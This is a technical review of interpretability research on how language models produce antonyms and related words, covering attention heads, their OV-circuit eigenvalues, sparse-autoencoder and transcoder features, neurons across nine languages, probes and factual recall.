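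Of the six tasks, only antonyms failed in both directions. Perhaps the heads that produce antonyms also help to infer the task, as Nam and colleagues suggest for the tasks that separate poorly. But the design allows another explanation, because they set $\lambda$ to be negative, which pushes unneeded gates towards zero. A head that only antonyms need would look unneeded in a fit on the other five tasks, so the gates could remove it even if it plays no part in inferring the task. In the formula as printed, the two nudges cancel, so this explanation applies only if the actual fit kept one of them. Fitting the gates on some antonyms and testing them on others would help decide between the two.

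### How the selection rule shapes the conclusion

Davidson and colleagues' 4 shared heads out of 20 and Yang and colleagues' 73% describe different heads, so the two results don't contradict each other. When Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found little overlap. A model could easily have one group of heads that changes with the style of the prompt and another that doesn't.

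Differences in method could explain why heads that recover up to 90% of performance are mostly missing from a list of the most causally important ones. The function-vector method patches one head at a time, at normal strength, and averages the effect over all tasks. Yang and colleagues patch a group of heads chosen for one task and amplify their outputs. Many heads that each have a small effect, or affect only a few tasks, would score low with the first method but high as a group with the second.

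Cutting off a ranked list also lowers the measured overlap, because a head that ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions can count as unshared however similar its effects. A lenient threshold raises the overlap by counting a head as shared even if it names the task on 60% of example prompts and only 12% of instruction prompts. Yang and colleagues' rule also requires the heads to produce words from the same list in both styles, so it partly builds in the finding that their outputs agree.

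Some of the difference that Davidson and colleagues found may not be due to instructions. Opiełka and colleagues used examples in all three of their formats, yet in the 70-billion-parameter Llama only 3 heads were among the ten most important for every format. Changing the layout alone can evidently replace many of the top heads. To isolate the effect of instructions, one would have to compare it with the effect of an equally large change of layout.

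The selection rules don't establish whether a signal that stays the same across prompts drives the answer. Concept vectors had almost no effect without examples, whereas lexical task heads often supplied the task to a bare cue. But the interventions differ. Opiełka and colleagues add one summed vector at a single layer, while Yang and colleagues replace each head's output where it occurs. Scoring the lexical task heads by representational similarity and patching the concept-vector heads as Yang and colleagues do would show whether the results differ because of the heads or the method.

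## Attention heads that turn a word into a related word

A head whose output reads as "pull" may only have copied that word from a position where another part of the model wrote it. The retrieval heads of Yang and colleagues are open to this doubt. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by examining the head's weights without running a prompt. If the OV circuit alone turns "push" into "pull", the head is capable of the conversion itself.

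### Reading a head's weights

The method extends Elhage and colleagues' table of how a head that attends to one word changes the score of every other. In models with MLPs, the word's vector first goes through the first MLP, which seems to complete the word's encoding. With $W_E$ as the input matrix and $W_U$ as the output matrix, the scores for a token $t$ are

$$\text{scores}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

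If "cold" ranks first for "hot", the head promotes "cold" most when it attends only to "hot". The ranking shows only what the head could write, because in a running model the vector at "hot" also contains the output of other early layers, and the head may not attend to "hot" at all.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used this method to find heads that move one step along an ordered sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "first" to "second". They tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head gets a token right if it scores the next item above every other item in the sequence, and it counts as a successor head if it gets more than half of the tokens right. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

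A single successor head can produce the next item in many sequences because the vectors it reads seem to encode an item's position separately from the sequence it belongs to. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues fitted two linear maps that split a token's vector into these two parts. Adding the position part of "III" to the sequence part of "January" gave "March", even though they fitted the maps without Roman numerals. The head didn't always produce the right next item from these combined vectors, so the split isn't exact.

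Antonyms look harder for a single head to produce, because the direction separating the two words seems to vary from pair to pair, and the head would have to reverse all of these directions.

### Antonym heads

The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* (2024) searched for such heads using 54 pairs of opposites, or 108 words, each a single token in every model studied. For each head, it computed the scores above, kept only those for the 108 words, and counted how often the opposite of the cue scored highest. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The best head in Pythia-1b, head 1 in layer 9, was right for just over 60% of the words.

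The test uses every pair in both directions, so a preference for common words can't explain a score above half. The 60% may be too low, because the test counted "soft" as an error when the head gave it as the opposite of "loud". But the test compared only words on the list, so the head would still pass on "hot" if it scored an unlisted word above "cold".

The writer studied 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters and judged by eye that 11 of them contain antonym heads. In the other two, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the best heads seem to be what the post calls category-induction heads, which promote every word in the cue's category, including the cue itself, similar words and opposites. One such head in Pythia-1b promotes "north", "south", "east" and "west" when the cue is "north".

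The difference is easier to see if we write "hot" as $c + d$ and "cold" as $c - d$, where $c$ is what the two words share and $d$ is what separates them. Suppose that $c$ and $d$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the head reads and writes words in the same encoding. Four simple heads would then behave like this when they attend to "hot":

| Head | Writes | Score of "hot" | Score of "cold" | Eigenvalue for $c$ | Eigenvalue for $d$ |
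| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | $c + d$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Category induction | $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonym | $c - d$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Suppression | $-c - d$ | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A category-induction head narrows the answer to words about temperature but leaves another part of the model to choose between them, while an antonym head does both. A head that wrote $c - 2d$ would also lower the score for "hot" while raising the score for "cold", and head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia-2.8b appears to do something like this.

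Larger models generally had better antonym heads, but in both the Pythia and GPT-2 families, the largest model's best head scored lower than the second-largest model's. The writer suspects that the largest models divide the task among several heads, but the post doesn't test this.

### Negative eigenvalues

Elhage and colleagues proposed that positive eigenvalues of the OV circuit are a sign of copying, and the forum post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* describes using this test to look for a copying head. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports that in nearly all of the top-scoring antonym heads in the 13 models, the largest eigenvalues of the OV matrix have negative real parts and almost no imaginary part. A random sample of heads doesn't show the pattern, and neither does the category-induction head in Pythia-1b.

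A head that exchanges opposites multiplies the difference between the two words by −1, so it should have negative eigenvalues, like the matrix that swapped "hot" and "cold" earlier. Consistent with this, the largest eigenvalues in Pythia-1b's antonym head have magnitudes close to 1 and no imaginary part. A head that cycled through the seven weekdays would need complex eigenvalues, because 1 is the only real number whose seventh power is 1.

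But a suppression head also has negative eigenvalues, as the table shows. An antonym head differs in having a positive eigenvalue for what a word and its antonym share. The writer suggests that some of the remaining eigenvalues may preserve this shared category, but didn't establish it.

The writer also tried to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions, with inconclusive results. One likely reason is that the head must convert between encodings as well as reverse directions. It reads the encoding that the early layers produce and writes in the one that the output layer reads, but an eigenvalue compares input and output as if both used the same encoding. If the output encoding reversed $d$, a copying head would have the negative eigenvalue and an antonym head the positive one.

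Calculating the eigenvalues of the 108-by-108 table of scores would avoid this problem, because both its rows and its columns stand for words. For a perfect antonym head, half of the eigenvalues would be positive and half negative. The post's evidence is an informal observation that words in a pair differ in sign along the supposed inverting directions more often than along random eigenvectors of the same head.

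### Removing antonym heads

To test whether models use these heads, the writer took the four models with the highest-scoring ones and gave each a list of the word pairs, such as "hot cold", with one pair per line. The writer then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and measured how much worse the model predicted the second word of each pair. Replacing the top-scoring antonym head's output hurt predictions most in two of the models, while a different head had a larger effect in each of the other two. That different head might help produce the opposite, or it might help the model recognise the pattern.

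This is reasonable evidence that some models rely on a single antonym head, though the four models were the most favourable cases. The layout is also easier for the head than a list with colons, because the model predicts "cold" at the position of "hot", where the head can read the cue directly. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the head has to attend from the last colon back to "big".

### Antonyms and comparatives in larger models

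Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, read heads' weights in much the same way for 20 relations, including antonyms and comparatives, in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. A head's score for a relation $R$ is the share of word pairs in a list $D_R$ for which the answer $t$ is among the head's top $k$ words for the cue $s$:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top-}k(s)\big]$$

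The whole vocabulary competes. For these two relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. The lists contain about 90 antonym pairs and 45 comparative pairs. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold that almost no random matrix passes. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Antonym heads | Best antonym score | Comparative heads | Best comparative score |
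| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 xl | 12 | 38% | 45 | 88% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 64% | 27 | 77% |
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 60% | 28 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 37% | 8 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11 | 62% | 25 | 57% |

Antonym heads therefore exist in models well above 3 billion parameters. However, this test doesn't require "cold" to score higher than "hot", so a category-induction head could pass it. The count in the forum post excludes that possibility but compares only 108 words, so the two tests would work better together. Every model has fewer synonym heads than antonym heads, which is somewhat reassuring. If most of the antonym heads promoted the whole category, one might expect them to pass the synonym test about as often.

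The same leniency may help explain why there are so many comparative heads. "Bigger" is close to "big" in meaning, so a head that promotes anything resembling "big" would probably pass. Elhelo and Geva also counted heads that suppress the related word, and found 5 to 29 per model for comparatives but only 0 to 4 for antonyms. This fits the same explanation, because a head that suppresses the cue would tend to suppress words close to it in meaning too. In Llama-3.1 8B, the strongest suppressing head for comparatives scores 81%, higher than the best promoting head.

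To check the scores against running models, they used neutral sentences such as "This is a document about hot" and read each head's output at the last word. Across the heads of each model in the table, scores from these outputs correlated with the original scores at 0.85 to 0.91 for antonyms and 0.76 to 0.88 for comparatives. The sentences contain no cue for an opposite, so antonym heads seem to promote opposites even when the task doesn't require them. However, the ranking of words in a head's output doesn't show how large that output is.

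If so, something else has to stop them from interfering when the right answer to "big" is "bigger". The prompt could control how much the heads attend to the cue. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small shows how this might work. Judging by its weights, it copies 88% of names, but it promotes only 23% of them in the neutral sentence and 92% in a list where each name is paired with itself. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the head's attention to the name changes with the context. They don't report a comparable test for antonym heads.

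### Removing comparative heads

The 13 relations for which Elhelo and Geva removed heads include comparatives but not antonyms. They used prompts such as "lovely-> lovelier; edgy-> edgier; big->" and set the outputs of the comparative heads at the last position to zero. For comparison, they removed equally many random heads, and they also tested how removing the comparative heads affected other tasks:

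| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Comparative heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 6.9B | 124 | 52% | 0% | 25% | 68%, 51% |
| Pythia 12B | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69 | 98% | 91% | 95% | 96%, 96% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 175 | 98% | 85% | 98% | 94%, 92% |

Pythia 12B gives the clearest result, although removing the heads also hurts its performance on other tasks. In Pythia 6.9B, removing random heads already halves accuracy, so general damage may explain part of the collapse. The Llama models lose little accuracy, and the loss in the 8-billion-parameter model is within the variation between random removals. These models can evidently form most comparatives without the heads, perhaps by using their MLPs.

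The test also removed many more heads than count as comparative heads. In Pythia 12B, only 28 heads reach the 15% threshold, but the test removed 150, continuing down the ranking to heads with much lower scores. The result therefore doesn't establish that the 28 heads alone are necessary. Some of the 150 may help the model infer the task from the two examples, which would also explain some of the damage to other tasks.

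For antonyms, the evidence that models need these heads comes from the four small models in the forum post. The evidence from the larger models is only correlational.

### What the heads do on ordinary text

Testing a head on word lists can identify one of its functions but miss others. When Gould and colleagues examined Pythia-1.4B's successor head on 128 random passages from a large text collection, they found that it also helps predict acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in prediction error. Part of the rest came from acronyms, copying and a tendency to promote any later item in a sequence, and 29% fitted none of these categories.

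Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HeadVis* that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across ordinary text. They base this on earlier work and their own study of heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows where a head attends in many passages and which features of the model's internal vectors account for that attention.

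One of their cases also involves a reversal of sign, like the antonym heads, but in the QK circuit. The test used 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, four correctly and one wrongly. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city. In the residual stream, a country's vector resembles those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform the vectors, the average is −0.47.

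Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does. In these sentences it appears to find the odd one out, but many of the passages where it is most active don't clearly fit that description. Some have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region.

The objection applies to the label "antonym head". The head gives the opposites of 60% of the words in a list, which shows that it can produce antonyms. But the forum post contains no test on ordinary text, so producing them may not be the head's main function, and the head may also be active in other tasks.

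Some effects of a head are not visible in single words. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the odd-one-out head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A method that starts from the input vector for "a" could not have predicted this.

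They also found induction heads that match loosely, including across antonyms. Such a head might attend from "hot" to whatever followed "cold" earlier in the text. They traced one loose induction head in detail, which matches rhyming sounds. Its loose matching happened entirely in the QK circuit, and its OV circuit only copied. If the heads that match antonyms work the same way, they use the relation between "hot" and "cold" without turning one into the other, and an analysis of their OV weights would classify them as copying heads.

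### Heads that copy meanings

Some attention heads copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* uses these "concept induction heads" to do arithmetic on words, such as subtracting "Greece" from "Athens". A word's full vector also contains information about its spelling, which would affect the difference. Doing the arithmetic only in the part of the space these heads write to should keep the meaning and leave out much of the rest.

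The follow-up also speculates that later MLPs may have learned to operate on the meanings that concept induction heads deliver, which would fit the vectors that Merullo and colleagues found in late MLPs. If so, a head could bring the meaning of "Japan" to the last position unchanged, and an MLP could add what is needed to reach "Tokyo". Antonyms would need more than one added vector, since no single vector can turn both "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", but neurons can respond differently to the two words and so write different things for each.

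## Neurons and features behind antonym answers in several languages

If MLPs help turn "big" into "small", they do so through their neurons. Each neuron takes the residual stream at one position as input, computes a number called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Antonyms in several languages are convenient for studying neurons because "small", "petit" and "小" have the same meaning but different spellings. A neuron that responds to all three presumably responds to their meaning.

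### From neurons to features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to get around this by describing the model's activations with a larger set of units. It is a small network that researchers train separately from the language model. Given a vector $x$ from the model, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

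Training pushes $\hat x$ towards $x$ while keeping nearly all entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to later layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, write the approximate output of the MLP in layer $\ell'$ as

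$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the features that read from layer $\ell$. For a small model whose vectors have 768 numbers, they trained 24,576 features per layer.

An attribution graph uses such features to trace one answer on one prompt. The researcher holds attention patterns and normalization at the values they had on that prompt. The remaining computation is linear, so each active feature's effect on later features and on the answer's logit can be calculated. The graph keeps only the largest effects. It misses whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

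### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and sorted the important features by hand into groups representing the operation (antonym), the concept (smallness) and the language of the prompt. In a summary of the work, Anthropic reports that the same features for smallness and oppositeness are active in all three languages. Together they trigger a concept of largeness, which the model then outputs in the language of the question.

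To test these labels, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one group at a time:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Answer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | Features for "hot" | "Cold" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | Features for another language | "Big" in that other language |

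The first swap is the most informative because synonym features from an English prompt also produced synonyms in French and Chinese. Claude's features for the operation therefore seem to represent the relation independently of language. By contrast, the function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues took from French pairs made a Llama model more likely to output French words.

The swaps needed activations several times stronger than normal, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they do on an ordinary prompt. The antonym features appear to get from "small" to "large" by affecting attention, which the method holds fixed. The graph therefore locates a signal for "opposite" and the resulting concept of largeness, but it doesn't explain how "small" becomes "large". An antonym head could be responsible, but the graph doesn't establish this.

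Lindsey and colleagues also found signs that English is the default output language, since the features for largeness promote the English word more directly than its equivalents in the other languages. Larger models seem to share more features across languages. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does.

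### The same question in Llama's neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study without a transcoder. They argue that ordinary neurons are good enough if one looks at each neuron's activation rather than at the MLP's summed output. On a test of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the model's preferences almost perfectly. SAE features did about as well, but neurons are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

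For antonyms, Arora and colleagues used the instruction-trained version of the same model. They asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic), for a total of 54 prompts. For each prompt, they used every neuron's activation and a gradient to estimate its contribution to the combined logits of the model's top five answers. They kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total.

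They then looked for neurons whose contributions track a property of the prompt. For a property such as "the cue is hot", they scored each neuron $v$ by

$$\text{AUROC}(v) = P\big(\text{Attr}_v(x^+) > \text{Attr}_v(x^-)\big)$$

where $x^+$ is a random prompt with the property and $x^-$ a random prompt without it. A score of 1 means that the neuron contributes more on every "hot" prompt than on any other, and 0.5 is chance. A score near 0 is just as informative as one near 1. Arora and colleagues found three kinds of neuron with scores above 0.9 or below 0.1:

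| Kind | What it tracks | Where in the 32 layers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | The language of the prompt | Throughout, with a peak at the end | A last-layer neuron for Chinese output |
| Concept | The cue word in any language | Mostly early and middle | A layer-16 neuron for "hot" |
| Attribute | The scale shared by the cue and its opposite | Middle | A layer-14 neuron for temperature |

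There were hundreds of language neurons and tens of the others. The model seems to connect words across languages early, since the automatic description of one layer-2 neuron for "cold" mentions both German "kalter" and Spanish "fria". The attribute neurons represent what "hot" and "cold" have in common. Like a category-induction head, they could narrow the answer to words about temperature, but they could not choose "cold" over "hot" by themselves.

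The number of language neurons is probably inflated because it includes neurons that respond to a single word of the prompt template. All six prompts in a language share the same template, so such a neuron separates that language from the others perfectly. One of the English neurons in the first layer responds to "Answer", which appears in every English prompt. A German neuron in the same layer responds to "Ant", presumably the start of "Antwort", the German for "answer".

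The concept neurons are ambiguous because every "big" prompt has "small" as its answer, so a neuron that represents the answer scores as well as one that represents the cue. For example, a neuron in layer 27 contributes 5% of the total on "big" prompts and nothing on the others, but its description mentions phrases for small things. At that depth, it may well be helping to produce "small". Prompts that ask for synonyms of "big" would separate the two possibilities, because the cue would stay the same while the answer changed.

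The descriptions may also be inaccurate. The neuron with the largest share on "slow" prompts, over 10%, is described as responding to "más" and "più", the Spanish and Italian words for "more". Arora and colleagues confirm that similar information is present and estimate that it contributes to the answer. They report no interventions on the antonym neurons, so this part of the replication doesn't reproduce the swaps by Lindsey and colleagues.

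### A neuron for capitals but none for antonyms

Arora and colleagues did not find a neuron that encodes "antonym" on every prompt. In the same model, they had found a state-capital neuron in layer 23 that was important on all 50 questions they used, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", by multiplying only this neuron's activation by a value from 0 to 2.

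The search for an antonym neuron was more demanding than the search using capitals. An antonym neuron had to be important in nine languages, so one that helped only in English would not have counted, while the questions about capitals were all in English and had the same wording. A fairer comparison would look for an antonym neuron in the English prompts alone, or ask about capitals in all nine languages.

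The 0.5% cut-off also favours concentrated signals. If 100 neurons each contributed 0.4%, they would account for 40% of the total, but none would appear in the circuit. One direction in activation space can be spread over many neurons like this, and a trained dictionary might represent it as a single feature. This could be why Lindsey and colleagues found antonym features while Arora and colleagues found no antonym neuron, although the two teams also studied different models.

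Attention heads may matter too. Arora and colleagues trace the influence of one MLP neuron on another, so any head that carries the signal for "opposite" is part of the connections between neurons and isn't listed separately. In another study of the same Llama model, lexical task heads output "opposite" on antonym prompts, which suggests that heads carry at least part of the signal.

The difference may also have a more basic cause. Capitals form a class of words, so one neuron can help by promoting the whole class or by suppressing the names of states. Antonyms form no such class, so a neuron for "opposite", like the antonym function vector of Todd and colleagues, would have to rely on later parts of the model to combine it with the cue.

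The closest candidate for a universal antonym neuron in Arora and colleagues' lists is a layer-19 neuron described as "tokens suggesting duality or contrast". It contributes nothing on "big" and "small" prompts, and its average contribution on the others is negative.

No single neuron dominates antonym questions across these nine languages the way one does for English questions about capitals. This is weak evidence about whether the model has a general representation of "opposite".

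### An antonym feature in Gemma

Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning*, did find an SAE feature for antonyms in a smaller model. They studied prompts made of example pairs, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, and distinguished detector features, which are active on the token that completes a task, from executor features, which are active just before the model has to complete it.

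In "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a detector for antonyms would be active at "cold" and "short", where the text has just given an opposite. An executor would be active at the colons, including the last one, where the model has to supply an opposite. Kharlapenko and colleagues found causal links from detectors to executors through attention and MLPs. This fits Bakalova and colleagues' account, in which the last separator gathers information about the task from the answers in the examples.

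They also found that adding an executor's direction to the residual stream can trigger a task without examples, much like a function vector, and that a sum of a few features approximates a task vector well. A function vector for antonyms could therefore be simpler than the list of ten heads suggests, with one feature for the relation and others for things like the format.

The antonym feature, number 11618, is an executor. Kharlapenko and colleagues illustrate it with web texts on which it is active, so its label doesn't depend only on artificial word lists. In Gemma 1 2B, the detectors for some tasks split into several features for individual tokens, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their SAEs. The number of features per task thus depends partly on the SAE, and a larger or better one might merge or split them differently.

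### Recognising an antonym pair

A model that can produce the opposite of "happy" might also represent that "happy" and "sad" are opposites when it reads both words. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested this in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a lexical database, for each of four relations: antonymy, synonymy, hypernymy (from a word to a more general one) and hyponymy (from a word to a more specific one). They also added 1,000 unrelated pairs.

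They put each pair into sentences such as "The word A relates to B", averaged the model's vectors over all tokens, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the relation. The probe had to choose between five classes, so chance is 20%. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. These are the accuracies in the best layer for each relation:

| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
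| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonymy | happy, sad | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponymy | dog, beagle | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernymy | dog, animal | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonymy | happy, joyful | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| None | dog, table | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Antonyms were the easiest relation in every model and synonyms the hardest. Information about the relations was spread broadly over the middle layers, with no clear "relation layer". The cosine similarity between two words' vectors could not explain the result, because it hardly distinguished antonyms from synonyms after the first layer.

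The high score seems compatible with Luisto's finding that a linear classifier could not tell antonyms from synonyms by the difference between two word vectors. Luisto encoded the two words separately, whereas Diera and Scherp encoded them together, so the model's nonlinear layers could compare the words before the probe received their output.

Spelling may explain some of the advantage for antonyms. WordNet contains many opposites that differ only by a prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy". Keeping the training words out of the test set doesn't remove this clue, because a probe can learn the "un-" pattern from one pair and apply it to another. Diera and Scherp report no separate result for opposites with different stems, so it is unclear how much of the 98% reflects meaning.

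The direction of a relation was harder to decode. When Diera and Scherp reversed the words in a pair and switched the label to match, accuracy dropped by 7 to 9 points for hypernymy and 24 to 29 points for hyponymy. The probe evidently relied partly on cues other than the order of the two words.

In a second experiment, Diera and Scherp intervened on SAE features. For each relation, they chose the features to which a probe gave the most weight, 256 out of 32,768 in Llama and 296 in the smaller models. They injected these features into unrelated pairs or removed them from pairs that had the relation. In Llama, injecting the antonym features moved a net 79% of unrelated pairs into the antonym class, and removing them made 62% of the antonym pairs lose their correct label. For synonyms, the figures were 66% and 24%. Hypernymy was easy to inject (69%) but harder to remove (35%), which they take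 as a sign that the model encodes it redundantly. In Pythia and GPT-2, no effect exceeded 25%.

These percentages describe the probe's decisions. Diera and Scherp did not measure changes in the words that the models produce, and they make no claims about them. They selected the features by how much the probe relies on them, so some effect on the probe was almost guaranteed. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, but random features would also tend to have small weights in the probe. The experiment shows that under 1% of the features is enough to change the decisions of an antonymy probe. It remains untested whether Llama uses the same features to get from "big" to "small".

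### Failed answers in Arabic

Shared features don't guarantee equally good answers in every language. Harrasse and colleagues studied this in models they trained themselves, so they could control the data. They trained their main models, which have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the data, and the other four languages shared the rest equally, so Arabic's share ranged from 2.5% in the most English-heavy mixture to 20% in the balanced one.

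In all of these mixtures, features in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more language-specific. The pattern also appeared in a model trained without any English, so the shared layers in that model can't depend on translating into English. A model trained mostly on English might still favour English.

The antonym prompt was *The opposite of "men" is*, followed by an opening quotation mark, in all five languages. Where the model answered correctly, the attribution graph contained a group of features for men and women together. In Arabic, the model trained on 90% English failed and lacked this group, which was present from the 50% mixture onwards. In most failures, the group was absent or only weakly active. A competing group for "men" seemed to make the model copy that word from the prompt.

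To test this explanation, Harrasse and colleagues built a steering vector from each group by summing its features' directions and multiplying by a coefficient. Adding the missing group to the Arabic run restored the correct answer. In every failed example they tried, strengthening the men-and-women group while weakening the "men" group also produced the correct answer.

The success of this intervention doesn't require any representation of "opposite". Write "men" as $c + d$ and "women" as $c - d$, with $c$ and $d$ perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose that the shared group points along $2c$ and the copying group along $c + d$. Adding the first with strength $\alpha$ and subtracting the second with strength $\beta$ gives

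$$v = 2\alpha c - \beta(c + d), \qquad v \cdot (c - d) = 2\alpha, \qquad v \cdot (c + d) = 2\alpha - 2\beta$$

The score for "women" rises by $2\alpha$ and gains $2\beta$ on the score for "men", simply because the vector promotes both words and then suppresses one. If the real features behave like this, the same vector would also produce "women" after a request for a synonym of "men". Harrasse and colleagues also tried coefficients of up to 30 in each direction and kept the ones that worked best, which makes a correct answer easier to obtain. The result supports their claim that the Arabic run lacks enough activity in these features, but the experiment covers only one pair of words and doesn't establish a general antonym circuit.

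They trace part of the remaining weakness to tokenization. They trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, but it still split Arabic words into more pieces than English words. By their count, 89% of the Arabic tokens were fragments without meaning, compared with 58% of the English tokens. The early layers have to reassemble such words before they can activate features for meaning. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the links from the input tokens to the relevant features tended to be (correlation −0.82). Tokenization may explain why Arabic still lagged behind English when both had the same share of the data. It can't explain why the Arabic group appears once Arabic has a larger share, because all the mixtures used the same tokenizer.

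## How a model looks up an attribute

A transformer computes the vector at each token from only that token and the ones before it, so in the prompt "Japan has the capital city of", the vector at "Japan" would be the same if the sentence went on to ask for a currency. The model has to combine the country with the relation somewhere between "Japan" and the final "of", where it predicts "Tokyo". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how this happens in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, an old model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 factual prompts per model, all of which the model completes correctly.

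They describe three stages:

1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final position.
3. Later attention heads at the final position extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it selectively. They zeroed the final position's attention to certain words in every head and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Because information blocked in one layer could cross in the next, they blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

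Blocking attention to the subject cut the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject later. The order was the same in prompts that mention the relation first.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for the first stage by using the logit lens to read the vector at the subject's position. They measured what share of its top 50 words occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, and this share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Removing the outputs of the early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

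For the third stage, the researchers looked at what each attention layer as a whole adds to the final position. In 68.2% of the prompts, the top word in at least one of these outputs was the model's answer. Blocking attention to the subject lowered this to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation lowered it to 31.5%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector the attention heads read, so the heads were not simply moving the subject's most prominent word. Giving them the subject's vector from an early layer reduced extraction by up to half, which shows that they rely on what the MLPs add.

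### Splitting a score by source

The total output of an attention layer hides what its heads do individually. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, separated them with direct logit attribution, which splits a word's final score into one share for each head and MLP. They also divided each head's share by the positions it reads from. At the final position $i$, the part of a head's share in the score of word $t$ that comes from position $j$ is

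$$\text{share}_j(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, A_{ij}\,\big(W_O W_V\, x_j\big)\cdot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the word's column in the output matrix and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the final normalization divides the vector, treated as a constant.

One example is head 15 in layer 22 of Pythia-2.8b, the main model in the study, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The head adds 1.08 to the score of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball" based on the words of the relation. It adds another 0.40 to "basketball" based on the name, which puts "basketball" ahead in the head's total, 1.43 to 1.35.

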